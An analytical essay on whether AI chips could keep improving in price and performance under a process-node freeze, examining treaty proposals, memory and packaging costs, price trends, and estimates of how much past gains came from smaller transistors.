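# AI hardware progress under a process-node freeze: packaging, chiplets, photonics and in-memory computing

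## What a process-node freeze would hold fixed

Artificial intelligence runs on computer chips, which are made mostly of transistors, microscopic electrical switches that turn on and off billions of times a second. For more than half a century, manufacturers have made transistors smaller so that more fit on the same piece of silicon, which has helped make computing steadily cheaper. The industry calls each generation of this manufacturing technology a process node and labels it in nanometres, as in "7 nm" or "3 nm". A process-node freeze, or node freeze, is a rule against making chips on any node finer than a stated one.

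The case for a process-node freeze starts from cost. Training the most capable AI models takes an enormous amount of computation, and people who want limits on AI expect the most dangerous uses to need a great deal too. While computing power stays expensive, only a few governments and companies can afford those uses, few enough for inspectors to track. A freeze would try to stop the best-known cause of falling prices, which is the move to more advanced process nodes. Factories could still make chips of the permitted kind, and owners could still use them.

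The price might still fall. Without smaller transistors, chipmakers can still stack memory beside the processor, join several pieces of silicon into one device, design chips more narrowly for neural networks, connect chips with light, or do arithmetic inside the memory itself.

### Proposals to slow or stop AI hardware

*Slowing Moore's Law*, by the pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen, is an early statement of the idea. (Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years.) The essay concerns whole brain emulation, the simulation of a human brain in software, which is estimated to need between 10^18 and 10^43 operations per second. Gwern argued that governments or a world authority could slow chip progress, and so delay emulation, by regulating chip factories, which are few and expensive. About twenty manufacturers could make chips at 130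 nm, an old node, but only five could at 22 or 20 nm. Gwern expressly declined to argue that governments should slow chip progress.

The essay also predicts that if all research ended, manufacturers could still squeeze some efficiency out of their existing factories, but the price drops "would quickly hit an asymptote", a level that prices approach but never pass. This is the essay's most important claim for a node freeze, but there are two reasons to be careful with it. First, Gwern imagined an end to all research, whereas a node freeze ends only one line of it. Second, Gwern relies elsewhere in the essay on the experience curve, the well-supported finding that manufacturers' costs fall as their cumulative output grows. In its usual form, each doubling of cumulative output cuts the unit cost by a similar percentage. If factories produced at a steady rate, each doubling would take longer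 than the last, so the price would fall ever more slowly, much as if it were approaching an asymptote. But demand for AI chips might keep output growing exponentially, in which case the fall need not slow at all.

Current proposals would restrict hardware in other ways. The most detailed comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit whose researchers think that superintelligent AI built with present methods would probably kill everyone. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) drafts a treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. The treaty would forbid training runs above 10^24 operations. Owners of any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to put it in a monitored facility. An international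 technical body would monitor AI chip production, from memory and logic fabrication through packaging and assembly, and production would halt wherever the body could not monitor it. The governing council could also cap the number of AI chips made each year. As a fallback if monitoring failed or smuggling could not be stopped, Scher and colleagues suggest banning all new AI chips, though they would rather let production continue because the chips are useful for permitted work.

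The draft treaty would not freeze process nodes, because it sets no limit on the node at which a monitored factory may work. The version on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, titled *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, mentions 28 nm only in its definition of "advanced computer chips", where the figure helps determine which sales to outside countries need approval.

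The treaty's limits on research do cover hardware, however. Article VIII lists as restricted both advances in the fabrication of "AI-relevant chips or chip components" and the design of "more performant or more efficient AI chips". MIRI's *Summary* (2026) repeats both. These limits are wider than a node freeze because they also cover better memory stacks, which are chip components, and better layouts of the same transistors, which are designs. They are also looser in two ways. First, the technical body would classify restricted research as either "Controlled", which may proceed under monitoring, or "Banned", and the text does not specify in advance which category chip design belongs to, though the commentary speaks of a ban. Second, a limit on research does not by itself stop a manufacturer from putting into production a technique that engineers have already developed.

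Scher and colleagues would restrict chip design because a data centre with more efficient chips draws less electricity for the same work and is easier to hide. The price of computing also matters. By their figures, sixteen H100s running at half their peak speed with 8-bit numbers would need about two years to reach the forbidden 10^24 operations. If peak performance per dollar of purchase price rose tenfold, the same $500,000 would buy the equivalent of 160 H100s, which would need only about ten weeks. Such a cluster would be illegal under the treaty, but its owner would no longer have to be rich, and Scher and colleagues already expect clusters of fewer than a hundred chips to be hard to find. They also cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of AI capability by a factor of three each year, a trend that no rule about transistors would directly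 affect.

Itay Knaan Harpaz, a technology executive, proposes a stricter measure in *We need a hardware moratorium now* (2026), a complete halt to the making and sale of new AI accelerators for data centres that train models. He argues that data centres are easy to hide but chip factories are not. The halt would stop production of existing accelerators as well as better ones. *Bring “Ban faster SIMD semiconductors” into the Overton window* proposes a narrower ban on faster chips of the type that applies one instruction to many numbers at once. This type includes graphics processors and most AI chips. The general-purpose processors in ordinary computers would be exempt.

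American legislators have mostly left chip technology alone. The summary of Sanders and Casar's *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (2026) describes a ban on superintelligence and a pause in advanced AI development, and it covers hardware, if at all, through export controls. Sanders's separate bill with Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, described in *Bernie Sanders and AOC introduce bill to pause building of new datacenters*, would limit data centre construction and some chip exports. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* defends requiring data centres that hold AI chips to register with the government and submit to inspection. None of these plans contains a pure node freeze, though a future agreement might include one.

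### What an AI chip consists of

Manufacturing starts with a wafer, a thin silicon disc that measures 300 mm across in modern factories. A lithography machine projects a pattern onto the wafer with light, and other machines etch the pattern and deposit material. The factory repeats this cycle many times until the wafer carries transistors with layers of wiring above them. A saw then cuts the wafer into rectangular pieces called dies.

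Two things keep dies small. One is the reticle limit, the largest area that a lithography machine can print in one exposure, which the research group Epoch AI puts at about 850 square millimetres in an analysis of the Chinese company Huawei's AI chips. The other is yield, the share of dies that work. Defects fall on a wafer more or less at random, so a large die is more likely to catch one. In the simplest model the yield is

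Y = e^(−D × A),

where D is the number of defects per unit of area and A is the area of the die. Huawei went from two dies of about 665 square millimetres in its 910C chip to two of about 400 in the newer Ascend 950, and Epoch AI thinks yield was the likely reason. At an assumed 0.2 defects per square centimetre, the formula gives a yield of 26% for the larger die and 45% for the smaller.

AI chips keep most of their data in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacked memory dies. The stacks sit right beside the logic die, which does the arithmetic, because the link between them needs thousands of very fine, short wires. An ordinary circuit board cannot carry wires that dense, so manufacturers mount logic and memory together on an interposer, usually a slab of silicon that holds copper wiring and no working transistors. The whole assembly is the package, which is what a customer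 buys as "a chip". Nvidia's Blackwell package holds two large logic dies and eight stacks of HBM. Dies designed to work together like this are called chiplets, and they let a package hold far more silicon than the reticle limit allows in one piece. Each part adds to the cost, and a package can fail even when every die in it works.

Process-node names no longer correspond to physical lengths, though they once came close. In 2005, Brown and Linden, whom Gwern quotes, could still write that each generation took its name from the smallest feature it could produce. According to Epoch AI, the best process in mass production at SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, belongs to the 7 nm class and fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre. N3P, a 3 nm process of the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, fits 224 million. If the names were lengths, the step from 7 to 3 would multiply density by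 (7/3)², or about 5.4, but the actual factor is about 2. The names now label generations, and only loosely, since Epoch AI also describes the same SMIC process as "5–7 nm-class".

### Three kinds of freeze

"Stop chips from getting better" can mean at least three different rules.

- **Node freeze:** no chip may come from a process node finer than a stated one.
- **Density freeze:** no chip may have more transistors in a given area than a stated number, however its maker achieves it.
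- **Performance freeze:** no AI chip may outperform the best existing one, whatever the cause of the improvement.

Bonding two logic dies from SMIC's 7 nm process one on top of the other puts 226 million transistors over each square millimetre of the package, slightly more than in one layer of TSMC's 3 nm process. Export controls keep the most advanced lithography machines out of China, so Huawei intends to stack logic this way under the name LogicFolding. Epoch AI expects Huawei's Ascend AI chips to start using the technique in 2030.

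A node freeze at 7 nm allows the stack, because each die comes from a permitted process. A performance freeze forbids it if it does AI work faster than the best chip already on sale. A density freeze allows it if density is measured per square millimetre of silicon, because the stack has twice the transistors on twice the silicon. If density is measured per square millimetre of the package's footprint, it has doubled and the stack is forbidden. A carelessly written footprint rule would also forbid every taller memory stack, because HBM is itself a stack of dies.

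The stack does not match a 3 nm chip in every respect. It uses two dies' worth of silicon, so it does not lower the cost per transistor as shrinking can, and the heat from both layers has to escape through the area of one. Still, the example shows that chips can improve even when the process node is frozen.

Density freezes and performance freezes also have gaps. A density freeze would block some improvements that a node freeze allows. For example, SMIC's next process should be about 20% denser than its present one, though both fall in the same nanometre class. But a density freeze would not stop manufacturers from improving circuit designs or putting four logic dies side by side in a package instead of two. A performance freeze would cover all of these improvements, but it is vaguer because someone has to choose what to measure. Under a limit on speed per chip, a manufacturer could still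 sell more chips at a lower price, whereas a limit on speed per dollar could prohibit the price cut. The proposed ban on faster parallel processors is a performance freeze for one family of chips, and MIRI's restriction on more efficient designs applies much the same idea to research.

### Training, prefill and decode

How much a frozen transistor holds back AI also depends on what the chip is doing. A language model consists of weights, numbers that determine how it turns input into output. Training runs huge amounts of text through the model and adjusts the weights a little after each batch. Inference, the use of the finished model, has two stages. In prefill, the chip processes the whole prompt at once. In decode, it produces the answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and each new token depends on those before it.

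These kinds of work strain different parts of the chip. A task takes at least as long as its arithmetic needs, and at least as long as its data need to arrive from memory:

time ≥ the larger of (operations ÷ peak operations per second) and (bytes moved ÷ memory bandwidth).

Memory bandwidth is the number of bytes per second that the processor can read from or write to its memory. A task is compute-bound when its arithmetic takes longer than moving its data, and more or faster transistors then help. When moving the data takes longer, the task is memory-bound, and extra arithmetic units would sit idle.

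Huawei's Ascend 950, for example, comes in two versions with the same logic dies. Epoch AI lists both with a peak of 2 × 10^15 operations per second with 4-bit numbers. The 950PR can move 1.6 terabytes per second to and from its memory, and the 950DT, which has HBM, can move 4. The example assumes a model with 100 billion 4-bit weights, or 50 gigabytes, that uses every weight once for each token, in one multiplication and one addition.

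| Ideal time for the task | Arithmetic, both versions | Reading the weights, 950PR | Reading the weights, 950DT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefill of a 1,000-token prompt | 100 ms | 31 ms | 12.5 ms |
| Decode of one token | 0.1 ms | 31 ms | 12.5 ms |

In prefill, the chip reads each weight once and uses it for all thousand tokens, so arithmetic limits the speed and the two versions are equally fast. In decode for a single user, it must read all 50 gigabytes to produce one token. The arithmetic units are busy for a tenth of a millisecond and then idle until the read finishes. The 950DT is 2.5 times as fast in decode, at about 80 tokens per second against 32 for the other version.

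Operators reduce the problem by batching, or decoding for many users together, so that each reading of the weights serves all of them. The 950PR would need a batch of a little over 300 users before the arithmetic took as long as reading the weights. Batching doesn't reduce reads of the KV cache, the record of each user's earlier tokens, because the chip must read every user's record separately. Training, like prefill, uses each weight for many tokens at a time, so it tends to be compute-bound within a chip. But it also runs across thousands of chips that must constantly exchange results, and Scher and colleagues note that, with the algorithms of 2025, it needs much more bandwidth between chips than inference does.

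Huawei sells the 950PR for prefill and reserves its scarce HBM for the 950DT. The 2.5-fold gain in decode comes entirely from the memory, with no change to the transistors that do the arithmetic.

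## What performance per dollar measures and what an AI chip costs

Peak performance is the speed of a chip's arithmetic units when they never wait for data. Achieved performance is their speed on a real task, which depends on memory, networks, software and the task itself. If the two versions of Huawei's Ascend 950 sold at the same price, they would offer the same peak performance per dollar, but the 950DT would do 2.5 times as much decoding.

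The dollars need defining too. Production cost is what a company spends to build the chip, and purchase price is what the customer pays for it, profit included. Lifetime cost adds the chip's electricity and its hosting in a data centre. For somebody who wants to train or run a model, the most useful measure is

lifetime performance per dollar = useful operations over the chip's life ÷ (purchase price + electricity + hosting).

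The number of useful operations a chip performs is its peak speed multiplied by the share of that peak it achieves and by the time it runs. Raising the achieved share from 30% to 45% therefore increases useful operations per dollar as much as a 50% faster peak would at the same cost. But the achieved share varies by task and companies rarely publish it, so comparisons over several years usually use peak performance and purchase price.

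### The price-performance trend

Epoch AI estimates that the average dollar spent on AI chips bought about 49% more peak performance each year from 2023 to 2025, with a 90% interval of 36% to 66%. At that rate a dollar buys twice as much every 1.7 years. For each quarter, Epoch AI added up the performance of all the chips sold, across 24 models, and divided it by what buyers spent on them in constant 2025 dollars:

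performance per dollar = Σ (TPP × units sold) ÷ Σ (price × units sold).

It then fitted an exponential curve to the twelve quarterly figures.

Total processing performance (TPP) is peak operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number. A chip that does 10^15 operations a second on 16-bit numbers and 2 × 10^15 on 8-bit numbers scores 1.6 × 10^16 bit-operations per second in both formats. A shorter number format alone does not raise the score, so users who can work with shorter numbers have gained more than 49% a year.

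Performance per dollar has grown unevenly. It rose by only 6% a year until the middle of 2024, then roughly doubled each year as Nvidia's Blackwell chips took over the market. The average growth rate, calculated from only the first and last quarters (5.6 × 10^11 and 1.4 × 10^12 bit-operations per second per dollar), is about 40% a year. One change of chip generation accounts for most of the rise, so projecting the trend far ahead is risky.

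Some of the rise in performance per dollar came from existing chips getting cheaper. Epoch AI assumes that the price of an H100 fell from $30,000 in 2023 to $26,000 in 2025. Adjusted for inflation, that means a dollar spent on an H100 bought 25% more performance in 2025 than in 2023.

### What a B200 costs to make

Epoch AI's *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half* breaks down the production cost of a Blackwell chip that reportedly sells for $30,000 to $40,000.

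| Part of the B200 | Production cost | Share |
|---|---|---|
| High-bandwidth memory (HBM) | $2,900 | 45% |
| Advanced packaging | $1,100 | 17% |
| Packaging losses | about $1,000 | 16% |
| Logic dies | $900 | 14% |
| Power delivery, circuit board, assembly and testing | about $500 | 8% |

The logic figure follows from Epoch AI's assumptions that a wafer costs $17,000 and that about 60% of the dies work. A wafer has room for roughly 64 dies of 800 square millimetres, so a working die costs about $440 and the pair about $890. The 192 gigabytes of memory cost about $15 each.

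Packaging losses include the dies and memory in each package that fails. Epoch AI estimates that between 65% and 95% of packages work. At 80%, a manufacturer has to buy $4,750 of dies and memory for every $3,800 it sells, a loss of $950. Estimates of this loss range from $420 to $1,700.

Logic dies account for about 14% of the chip's production cost, or nearer 18% counting the dies lost in failed packages. If a finer process node doubled both the peak speed and the price of the logic dies, the whole chip would cost about 18% more to make, but peak performance per dollar of production cost would rise by about 70%. Smaller transistors are valuable mainly because they raise the performance of a package whose other parts are expensive, and a node freeze would prevent that gain.

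### Memory prices

Epoch AI estimates that memory's share of component spending across the chips designed by Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon rose from 52% in early 2024 to 63% in late 2025, while logic stayed at 13% to 14% and packaging fell from 19% to 15%. The B200's memory share of 45% is lower partly because its breakdown lists packaging losses separately.

Prices then rose steeply. HBM is a form of DRAM, the standard working memory of computers. According to the market research firm Counterpoint, cited in TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets*, DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 369% higher than a year earlier, although shipments grew only about 4%. The average price was therefore about four and a half times as high as the year before.

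The increases slowed in the autumn. Evertiq's *AI keeps memory prices climbing in Q4 as consumer demand weakens* (2026) reports that TrendForce, another research firm, expected contract prices for conventional DRAM to rise by 10% to 15% in the fourth quarter. But the shortage was getting worse. *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%* (Han, 2026) cites industry sources who said that supply from the leading manufacturers would shrink by 30% to 50% over the next two to three quarters.

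TrendForce also forecasts that HBM4, the newest generation, will cost $3 to $5.50 per gigabit in 2027, or $24 to $44 per gigabyte, according to EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026). If the B200's memory cost that much, the chip would cost roughly $8,600 to $13,400 to make, and logic would be 7% to 11% of the total. HBM4 is faster than the B200's memory, so the comparison is not exact, but it shows that performance per dollar can fall for reasons unrelated to transistors.

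### Profit margins

The B200 sells for $30,000 to $40,000, about five or six times what it costs to make. Selling it at cost would raise peak performance per dollar of purchase price by the same factor, a one-time gain equal to about four years of the 49% trend.

In practice the possible price cut is smaller, because the $6,400 leaves out research, software and sales. Most customers buy whole servers or racks, and Nvidia probably keeps a smaller share of the price on those. In the quarter that ended in October 2026, Nvidia reported a gross margin (the share of revenue left after production costs) of 74.8%, compared with roughly 80% for the B200 alone. After research and other running expenses, its operating profit was $77.5 billion on revenue of $115.8 billion, so it could have cut prices by about two-thirds on everything it sold and still broken even.

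Google and Amazon already avoid much of this margin by designing their own chips and paying manufacturing partners to make them. Epoch AI's price-performance data use what the two companies pay as the price of those chips. On that basis, Google's TPU v6e delivers 5.9 times as much peak performance per dollar as an H100 at its 2025 price. Part of the difference arises because the H100's price includes Nvidia's profit, while the TPU's figure includes no profit for Google.

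A node freeze could raise or lower margins. Rivals could catch up with Nvidia more easily if the best permitted node stopped changing, and competition would lower prices, but a shortage of parts would raise them. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 the four largest designers of AI chips used over 90% of the world's HBM and of CoWoS, TSMC's advanced packaging, but only about 12% of its 3 to 5 nm logic. Manufacturers could therefore make many more AI chips on existing nodes if they expanded memory and packaging production, which a rule about logic nodes would not prevent.

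### Electricity and the rest of the data centre

A chip that draws 1 kW around the clock for four years uses about 35,000 kWh. Cooling and other overhead might add 20%, which brings the electricity bill to about $3,400 at $0.08 per kWh. Electricity is then 9% of the combined cost of chip and electricity if the chip is bought at $35,000, and about a third if it is bought at its production cost of $6,400.

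Selling at cost would therefore cut the chip's price by a factor of five or six but raise lifetime performance per dollar by only a factor of four, because the combined cost would fall from about $38,400 to $9,800. Saving electricity would also matter much more. Halving the power needed for the same work would lower the total by 17% if the chip sold at production cost, compared with only 4% at the market price.

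Buyers also have to pay for more than the chip. Morgan Stanley estimates that Nvidia will charge $55,000 for each of its newer Rubin chips and that a rack of 72 will cost about $7.8 million, according to Tom's Hardware. The Rubin chips account for about half of that price, and the rest covers processors, memory, networking, cooling and other parts. Halving the chip price would therefore make the rack only about a quarter cheaper.

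Estimates of how much of the total goes to memory differ widely. Morgan Stanley estimates that memory makes up about 25% of the cost of a rack. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) forecasts that DRAM and flash storage will take 47% of the large cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 and 68% in 2027. TrendForce counts purchases for all kinds of servers, but that hardly explains such a large gap.

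Electricity remains a small share of the cost even with the buildings included. Foxconn, which assembles servers, estimates that a Rubin data centre costs more than $47 billion per gigawatt and that its power costs about $1.3 billion a year, according to Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA Rubin Ultra rack costs could reach $21 million*. Over four years, power would be about a tenth of the total.

### How a fixed node gets cheaper

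Wafers from an unchanged process node usually become cheaper to make as the node ages, partly because the factory pays off its equipment. TSMC depreciates equipment over five years and buildings over ten. *Leading Edge Foundry Wafer Prices* (Jones, 2020) estimates that the cost of making a wafer falls by more than half once the equipment is fully depreciated. TSMC and its competitors pass on only part of this saving to customers and keep the rest as a higher margin on old nodes. If demand for AI chips kept growing during a freeze, manufacturers would also have to build new factories for the old node, and these would not have the saving until their own equipment was paid off.

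Yields also improve as engineers find and remove the causes of defects. If 90% of the B200's logic dies worked instead of 60%, the two dies in each chip would cost about $600 instead of $900. Raising the packaging yield from 80% to 95% would save more, about $750 per chip. Both improvements would still be possible under a node freeze.

Experience also lowers costs in other ways, such as faster production and less waste. Goldberg, Juhász and colleagues (2026), in *Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector*, studied wafer prices from 2004 to 2019 and estimated a learning rate of around 22%. A learning rate is usually the fall in cost with each doubling of cumulative output. If a factory has run at a steady rate for five years and continues at that rate, its costs would fall by about 5% a year over the next five years and 2.5% a year over the ten after that. Goldberg and colleagues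 also found that experience spreads between factories and across borders, so a factory's costs depend on the whole industry's output as well as its own.

Wafer prices from older nodes give an idea of how much prices could fall during a freeze. *Quality-Adjusted Price Measurement* (Byrne, Kovak and Michaels, 2017) used records of more than 6,000 purchases from contract chipmakers between 2004 and 2010. It compared prices only for the same type of wafer from the same country, so a shift in purchases to newer technology did not count as a price change. The resulting index fell from 100 to 48, or about 10.5% a year. But new nodes kept drawing customers away from older ones in those years, which probably helped push prices down. During a freeze, the best permitted node would not lose customers this way.

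Later declines look slower. eeNews Analog's *TSMC ramps revenue per wafer, other foundries dip* gives figures for three manufacturers that had no node finer than 12 to 14 nm. Between 2014 and 2019, revenue per wafer fell by 2% at GlobalFoundries, 14% at UMC and 19% at SMIC. SMIC's decline, the largest, is only about 4% a year, though prices for any single node may have fallen faster if the companies were selling more of their newer, more expensive wafers.

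TSMC's prices have held up even better. The earlier prices below are estimates from HWCooling's *TSMC’s 1.6nm chips will be unprecedentedly expensive*, and the later ones come from an undated interview with a TSMC customer that In Practise published.

| TSMC node | Earlier wafer price | Later wafer price |
|---|---|---|
| 28 nm | $3,000 (2014) | under $3,000 |
| 7 nm | $10,000 (2018) | about $9,000 |
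| 5 nm | $16,000 (2020) | about $17,000 |

The customer in the interview plans on prices falling by 2% a quarter, or about 8% a year, which is faster than the table suggests. The two sets of prices come from different sources, so small differences between them mean little. Still, neither 7 nm nor 5 nm shows anything close to the halving that Byrne and colleagues found.

Moving to a finer node may no longer make transistors cheaper. In *Foundry Economics in the AI Age*, Bajarin (2026) estimates that the cost of making a billion transistors on a large AI die rises from about $5.40 on TSMC's 5 nm node to around $11 on its upcoming 1.6 nm node, A16. He is more confident of the direction than of the exact figures. If he is right, chipmakers frozen at 5 nm would miss out on faster and more efficient transistors, but those transistors would have cost more to make.

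Cheaper wafers would lower the cost of making an AI chip only slightly. At the rate Byrne and colleagues measured, wafer prices would take about six years to halve, and halving them would cut the cost of making a B200 by less than a tenth.

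## How much of past improvement came from smaller transistors

Since cheaper wafers would help so little, most further progress under a node freeze would have to come from chips that do more work. Past AI chips give some idea of how much improvement is possible, if the gains from smaller transistors can be separated from the other gains. Estimates of the transistors' share differ widely, mainly because smaller transistors and better designs usually arrived in the same chip.

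### Dally's thousandfold gain

Bill Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, attributes most of the improvement to design. *Hardware for Deep Learning* (Dally, 2023) shows a thousandfold gain in the peak inference speed of Nvidia chips over roughly ten years, from 3.94 trillion operations per second on the K20X of 2012 to about 4,000 trillion on the H100. *DL Efficiency Through Technology* (Dally, 2024) adds the B200, which reaches 20,000 trillion.

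| Source of the gain | K20X to H100 | K20X to B200 |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter number formats | 16× | 32× |
| Complex instructions | 12.5× | 12.5× |
| Finer process nodes | 2.5× | 3× |
| Sparsity | 2× | 2× |
| Larger die area | – | 2× |
| All factors multiplied | 1,000× | 4,800× |

The K20X worked with 32-bit numbers, while the H100 can use 8-bit numbers and the B200 can use 4-bit numbers. Arithmetic on shorter numbers needs much smaller circuits. A single complex instruction starts a whole block of matrix arithmetic. Sparsity means skipping multiplications by zero, which the H100 can do when at least two of every four neighbouring weights are zero.

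If Dally's split is right, a freeze at 28 nm, the K20X's node, would have made the H100 only 2.5 times slower. One reason to doubt this is that the operations he compares are not equivalent. An 8-bit multiplication is less precise than a 32-bit one, and the sparsity factor counts work that the chip skips. In *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) criticise a similar comparison, Huang's law, for mixing number formats, and they think it implausible that formats can keep getting shorter. They find that peak 16-bit speed doubled every 1.43 years between 2007 and 2025, and that mixing formats nearly doubles the apparent rate of progress.

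The second reason is that the H100 has far more transistors.

### Speed per transistor

According to Wccftech's *NVIDIA Hopper H100 With 4th Gen Tensor Core Is Twice As Fast*, the die used in the K20X had 7.1 billion transistors on 551 square millimetres, and the H100 has 80 billion on 814. That is about 11 times as many, of which a factor of 7.6 came from density and 1.5 from the larger die. The clock also sped up, from 0.73 GHz to about 1.85 GHz. The thousandfold gain therefore splits in another way:

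1,000 ≈ 11 (transistors) × 2.5 (clock speed) × 36 (operations per transistor in each clock cycle).

Dally's process factor equals the rise in clock speed. If he derived it from clock speed, his factors for instructions and number formats include the gains from extra transistors.

Neither split is wrong, because the gain needed both more transistors and the new instructions and formats. The H100's matrix instructions are useful because the chip has thousands of multipliers to keep busy, and the K20X had no room for that many. But without the new instructions and formats, 11 times as many transistors would have given roughly 11 times the speed at the same clock.

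The effect of a node freeze depends on how fast a chip designers could have built with the old transistors. They could still have used the H100's circuits and larger die, but they would have lost the factor of 7.6 from density and some or all of the factor of 2.5 from clock speed. By this rough estimate, a freeze at 28 nm would have made the H100 between 8 and 19 times slower. That is a much larger loss than Dally's factor of 2.5, but the H100 would still have been at least 50 times faster than the K20X.

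Comparing peak speeds at a fixed 16-bit format, without sparsity, shows when the design gains arrived. The table combines transistor counts from Wccftech with peak speeds from Dally and from Epoch AI's list of AI hardware.

| Nvidia chips | Process | Transistors | Peak 16-bit speed | Speed per transistor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P100 to V100 (2016–2017) | 16 nm to 12 nm | 1.4× | 5.9× | 4.3× |
| V100 to A100 (2017–2020) | 12 nm to 7 nm | 2.6× | 2.5× | 1.0× |
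| A100 to H100 (2020–2022) | 7 nm to 5 nm class | 1.5× | 3.2× | 2.1× |
| H100 to GB300 (2022–2025) | within 5 nm class | 2.6× | 2.5× | 1.0× |

The first step, from the P100 to the V100, is the best evidence for Dally's view. The V100's 12 nm process was a refinement of 16 nm, and its transistors were packed only about 3% more densely than the P100's. Speed per transistor still rose more than fourfold within about a year, because the V100 introduced tensor cores, circuits built to multiply small matrices.

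After 2017, most of the improvement came from higher transistor density. The V100 and H100 dies are almost exactly the same size, so any extra transistors came from packing them more tightly. Peak speed rose eightfold, or three doublings, and density accounts for 1.9 of them. That works out at about 29% a year from density and 15% a year from everything else, including faster clocks. *KHARMA* (2024), a paper on software for simulating the surroundings of black holes, similarly reports that graphics processors' speed doubled about every two years between 2006 and 2023, and attributes the growth to their rising transistor counts.

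The share of past improvement that came from smaller transistors depends heavily on whether the period includes the arrival of tensor cores, a gain that cannot be repeated. By Dally's figures, fetching and decoding an instruction used to take 20 times as much energy as the simple 16-bit operation it started. For a 16-bit matrix instruction, this overhead is 22% of the operation's energy, so removing all of it would save less than a fifth of the total.

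### A model of what shrinking adds

Davies and Sankaralingam (2025), in *Defying Moore*, ask how much faster an existing design would run if a manufacturer simply moved it to a finer node. They divide a program's running time into compute-bound work, memory-bound work and work limited by latency, meaning delays that extra arithmetic units or bandwidth do little to shorten. The overall gain is

speed-up = 1 ÷ (r_bw/s_bw + r_c/s_c + r_l/s_l),

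where r_bw, r_c and r_l are the shares of time that go to bandwidth, computation and latency on the older chip, and each s is the factor by which that part speeds up. The three shares add up to 1.

For a move from 12 nm to 3 nm, Davies and Sankaralingam assume that 6.7 times as many arithmetic units fit in the same area and that each runs 2.165 times as fast, so s_c is 14.5. They set s_bw to 1, because faster memory does not require finer logic. For latency they raise the area factor to a power between 0.25 and 1. A power of 0.5 makes s_l about 2.6. They represent language models with r_c = 0.64, r_l = 0.10 and therefore r_bw = 0.26:

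speed-up = 1 ÷ (0.26/1 + 0.64/14.5 + 0.10/2.6) = 1 ÷ (0.26 + 0.044 + 0.039) ≈ 2.9.

Memory now takes three-quarters of the remaining time. Even infinitely fast arithmetic would raise the gain only to about 3.3. In the same model, moving from 12 nm to 7 nm gives a factor of 2.0, so moving from 7 nm to 3 nm gives a further factor of only 1.45 (2.9 ÷ 2.0).

A 3 nm wafer also costs 55% more than a 7 nm one in the price estimates that Davies and Sankaralingam use, so performance per dollar spent on wafers would fall slightly. But if logic makes up 18% of the chip's production cost, as in the B200 once packaging losses are counted, the total cost would rise by only about 10%, and performance per dollar of production cost would rise by about 30%.

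Davies and Sankaralingam tested the formula on a real node change, from the 12 nm V100 to the 7 nm A100. It predicted gains of 1.8 to 2.4 times for six AI programs, and the measured gains were 1.2 to 2.2 times. The prediction was close for BERT, a language model from 2018 (2.3 against 2.1), but much too high for a recommendation system (1.8 against 1.2). The results support the formula, but they provide little evidence about the assumption that bandwidth stays fixed, because the test used the A100's actual memory bandwidth, which is about 1.7 times the V100's.

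That assumption is a fair way to isolate the transistor's contribution, but it matters a great deal because chipmakers improve memory and logic together. Del Sozzo and colleagues find that the memory bandwidth of Nvidia's data centre chips doubled every 3.4 years, which is a fourfold rise in about seven years. The table below puts a fourfold rise into the formula. Its last two rows use illustrative shares, one set for strongly compute-bound work and one for strongly memory-bound work.

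| Time spent on arithmetic / memory / latency | 3 nm transistors only | Fourfold memory bandwidth only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64% / 26% / 10% (*Defying Moore*) | 2.9× | 1.2× | 6.8× |
| 90% / 10% / 0% | 6.2× | 1.1× | 11.5× |
| 10% / 90% / 0% | 1.1× | 3.1× | 4.3× |

In the first row, smaller transistors multiply the speed by 2.9 if memory stays the same, but by more than five if memory has also improved. If memory keeps getting faster, a node freeze would therefore forgo more than a 2.9-fold gain. The exception is memory-bound work, such as decoding for a few users at a time, where better memory alone delivers most of the gain.

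The choice of programs is another weakness, because all six predate today's large language models, and BERT was made more to analyse text than to write it. The 64% share is also an odd choice, because it describes BERT on a hypothetical 3 nm successor to the H100, while the formula needs shares on the older chip. On the V100, a real 12 nm chip, BERT spent 72% of its time on arithmetic, and a speech recognition program spent 80%. With those shares, the formula gives gains of 3.2 and 4.5. Large training runs could well exceed the 2.9 that Davies and Sankaralingam call a best case.

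### Galileo, a simulated 12 nm chip

The second half of *Defying Moore* describes Galileo, a new chip design that uses the old transistors. Galileo is a grid of small cores, each with its own slice of memory. In a graphics processor, the cores repeatedly request data and move it in and out of large temporary stores. A neural network's data movements are predictable, so Galileo's compiler can plan them in advance, and the memory slices send data to the cores before the cores request it. As a result, the arithmetic units spend less time idle and the chip reads its external memory less often.

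Davies and Sankaralingam simulated two versions, one to compete with the A100 and one with the H100.

| | Galileo G7 | A100 | Galileo G5 | H100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Process | 12 nm | 7 nm | 12 nm | 5 nm |
| Die area (mm²) | 498 | 840 | 830 | 840 |
| Peak 16-bit speed (trillion operations/s) | 324 | 312 | 590 | 756 |
| Memory (GB) | 16 | 40 | 32 | 80 |
| Power (W) | 200 | 250 | 350 | 350 |
| Inference speed relative to Nvidia's chip | 2.5× | – | 1.4× | – |
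| Training speed relative to Nvidia's chip | 2.2× | – | 1.1× | – |

If these results held in manufactured chips, good design could make up for about two generations of process technology, but I would not put much weight on the exact numbers.

 

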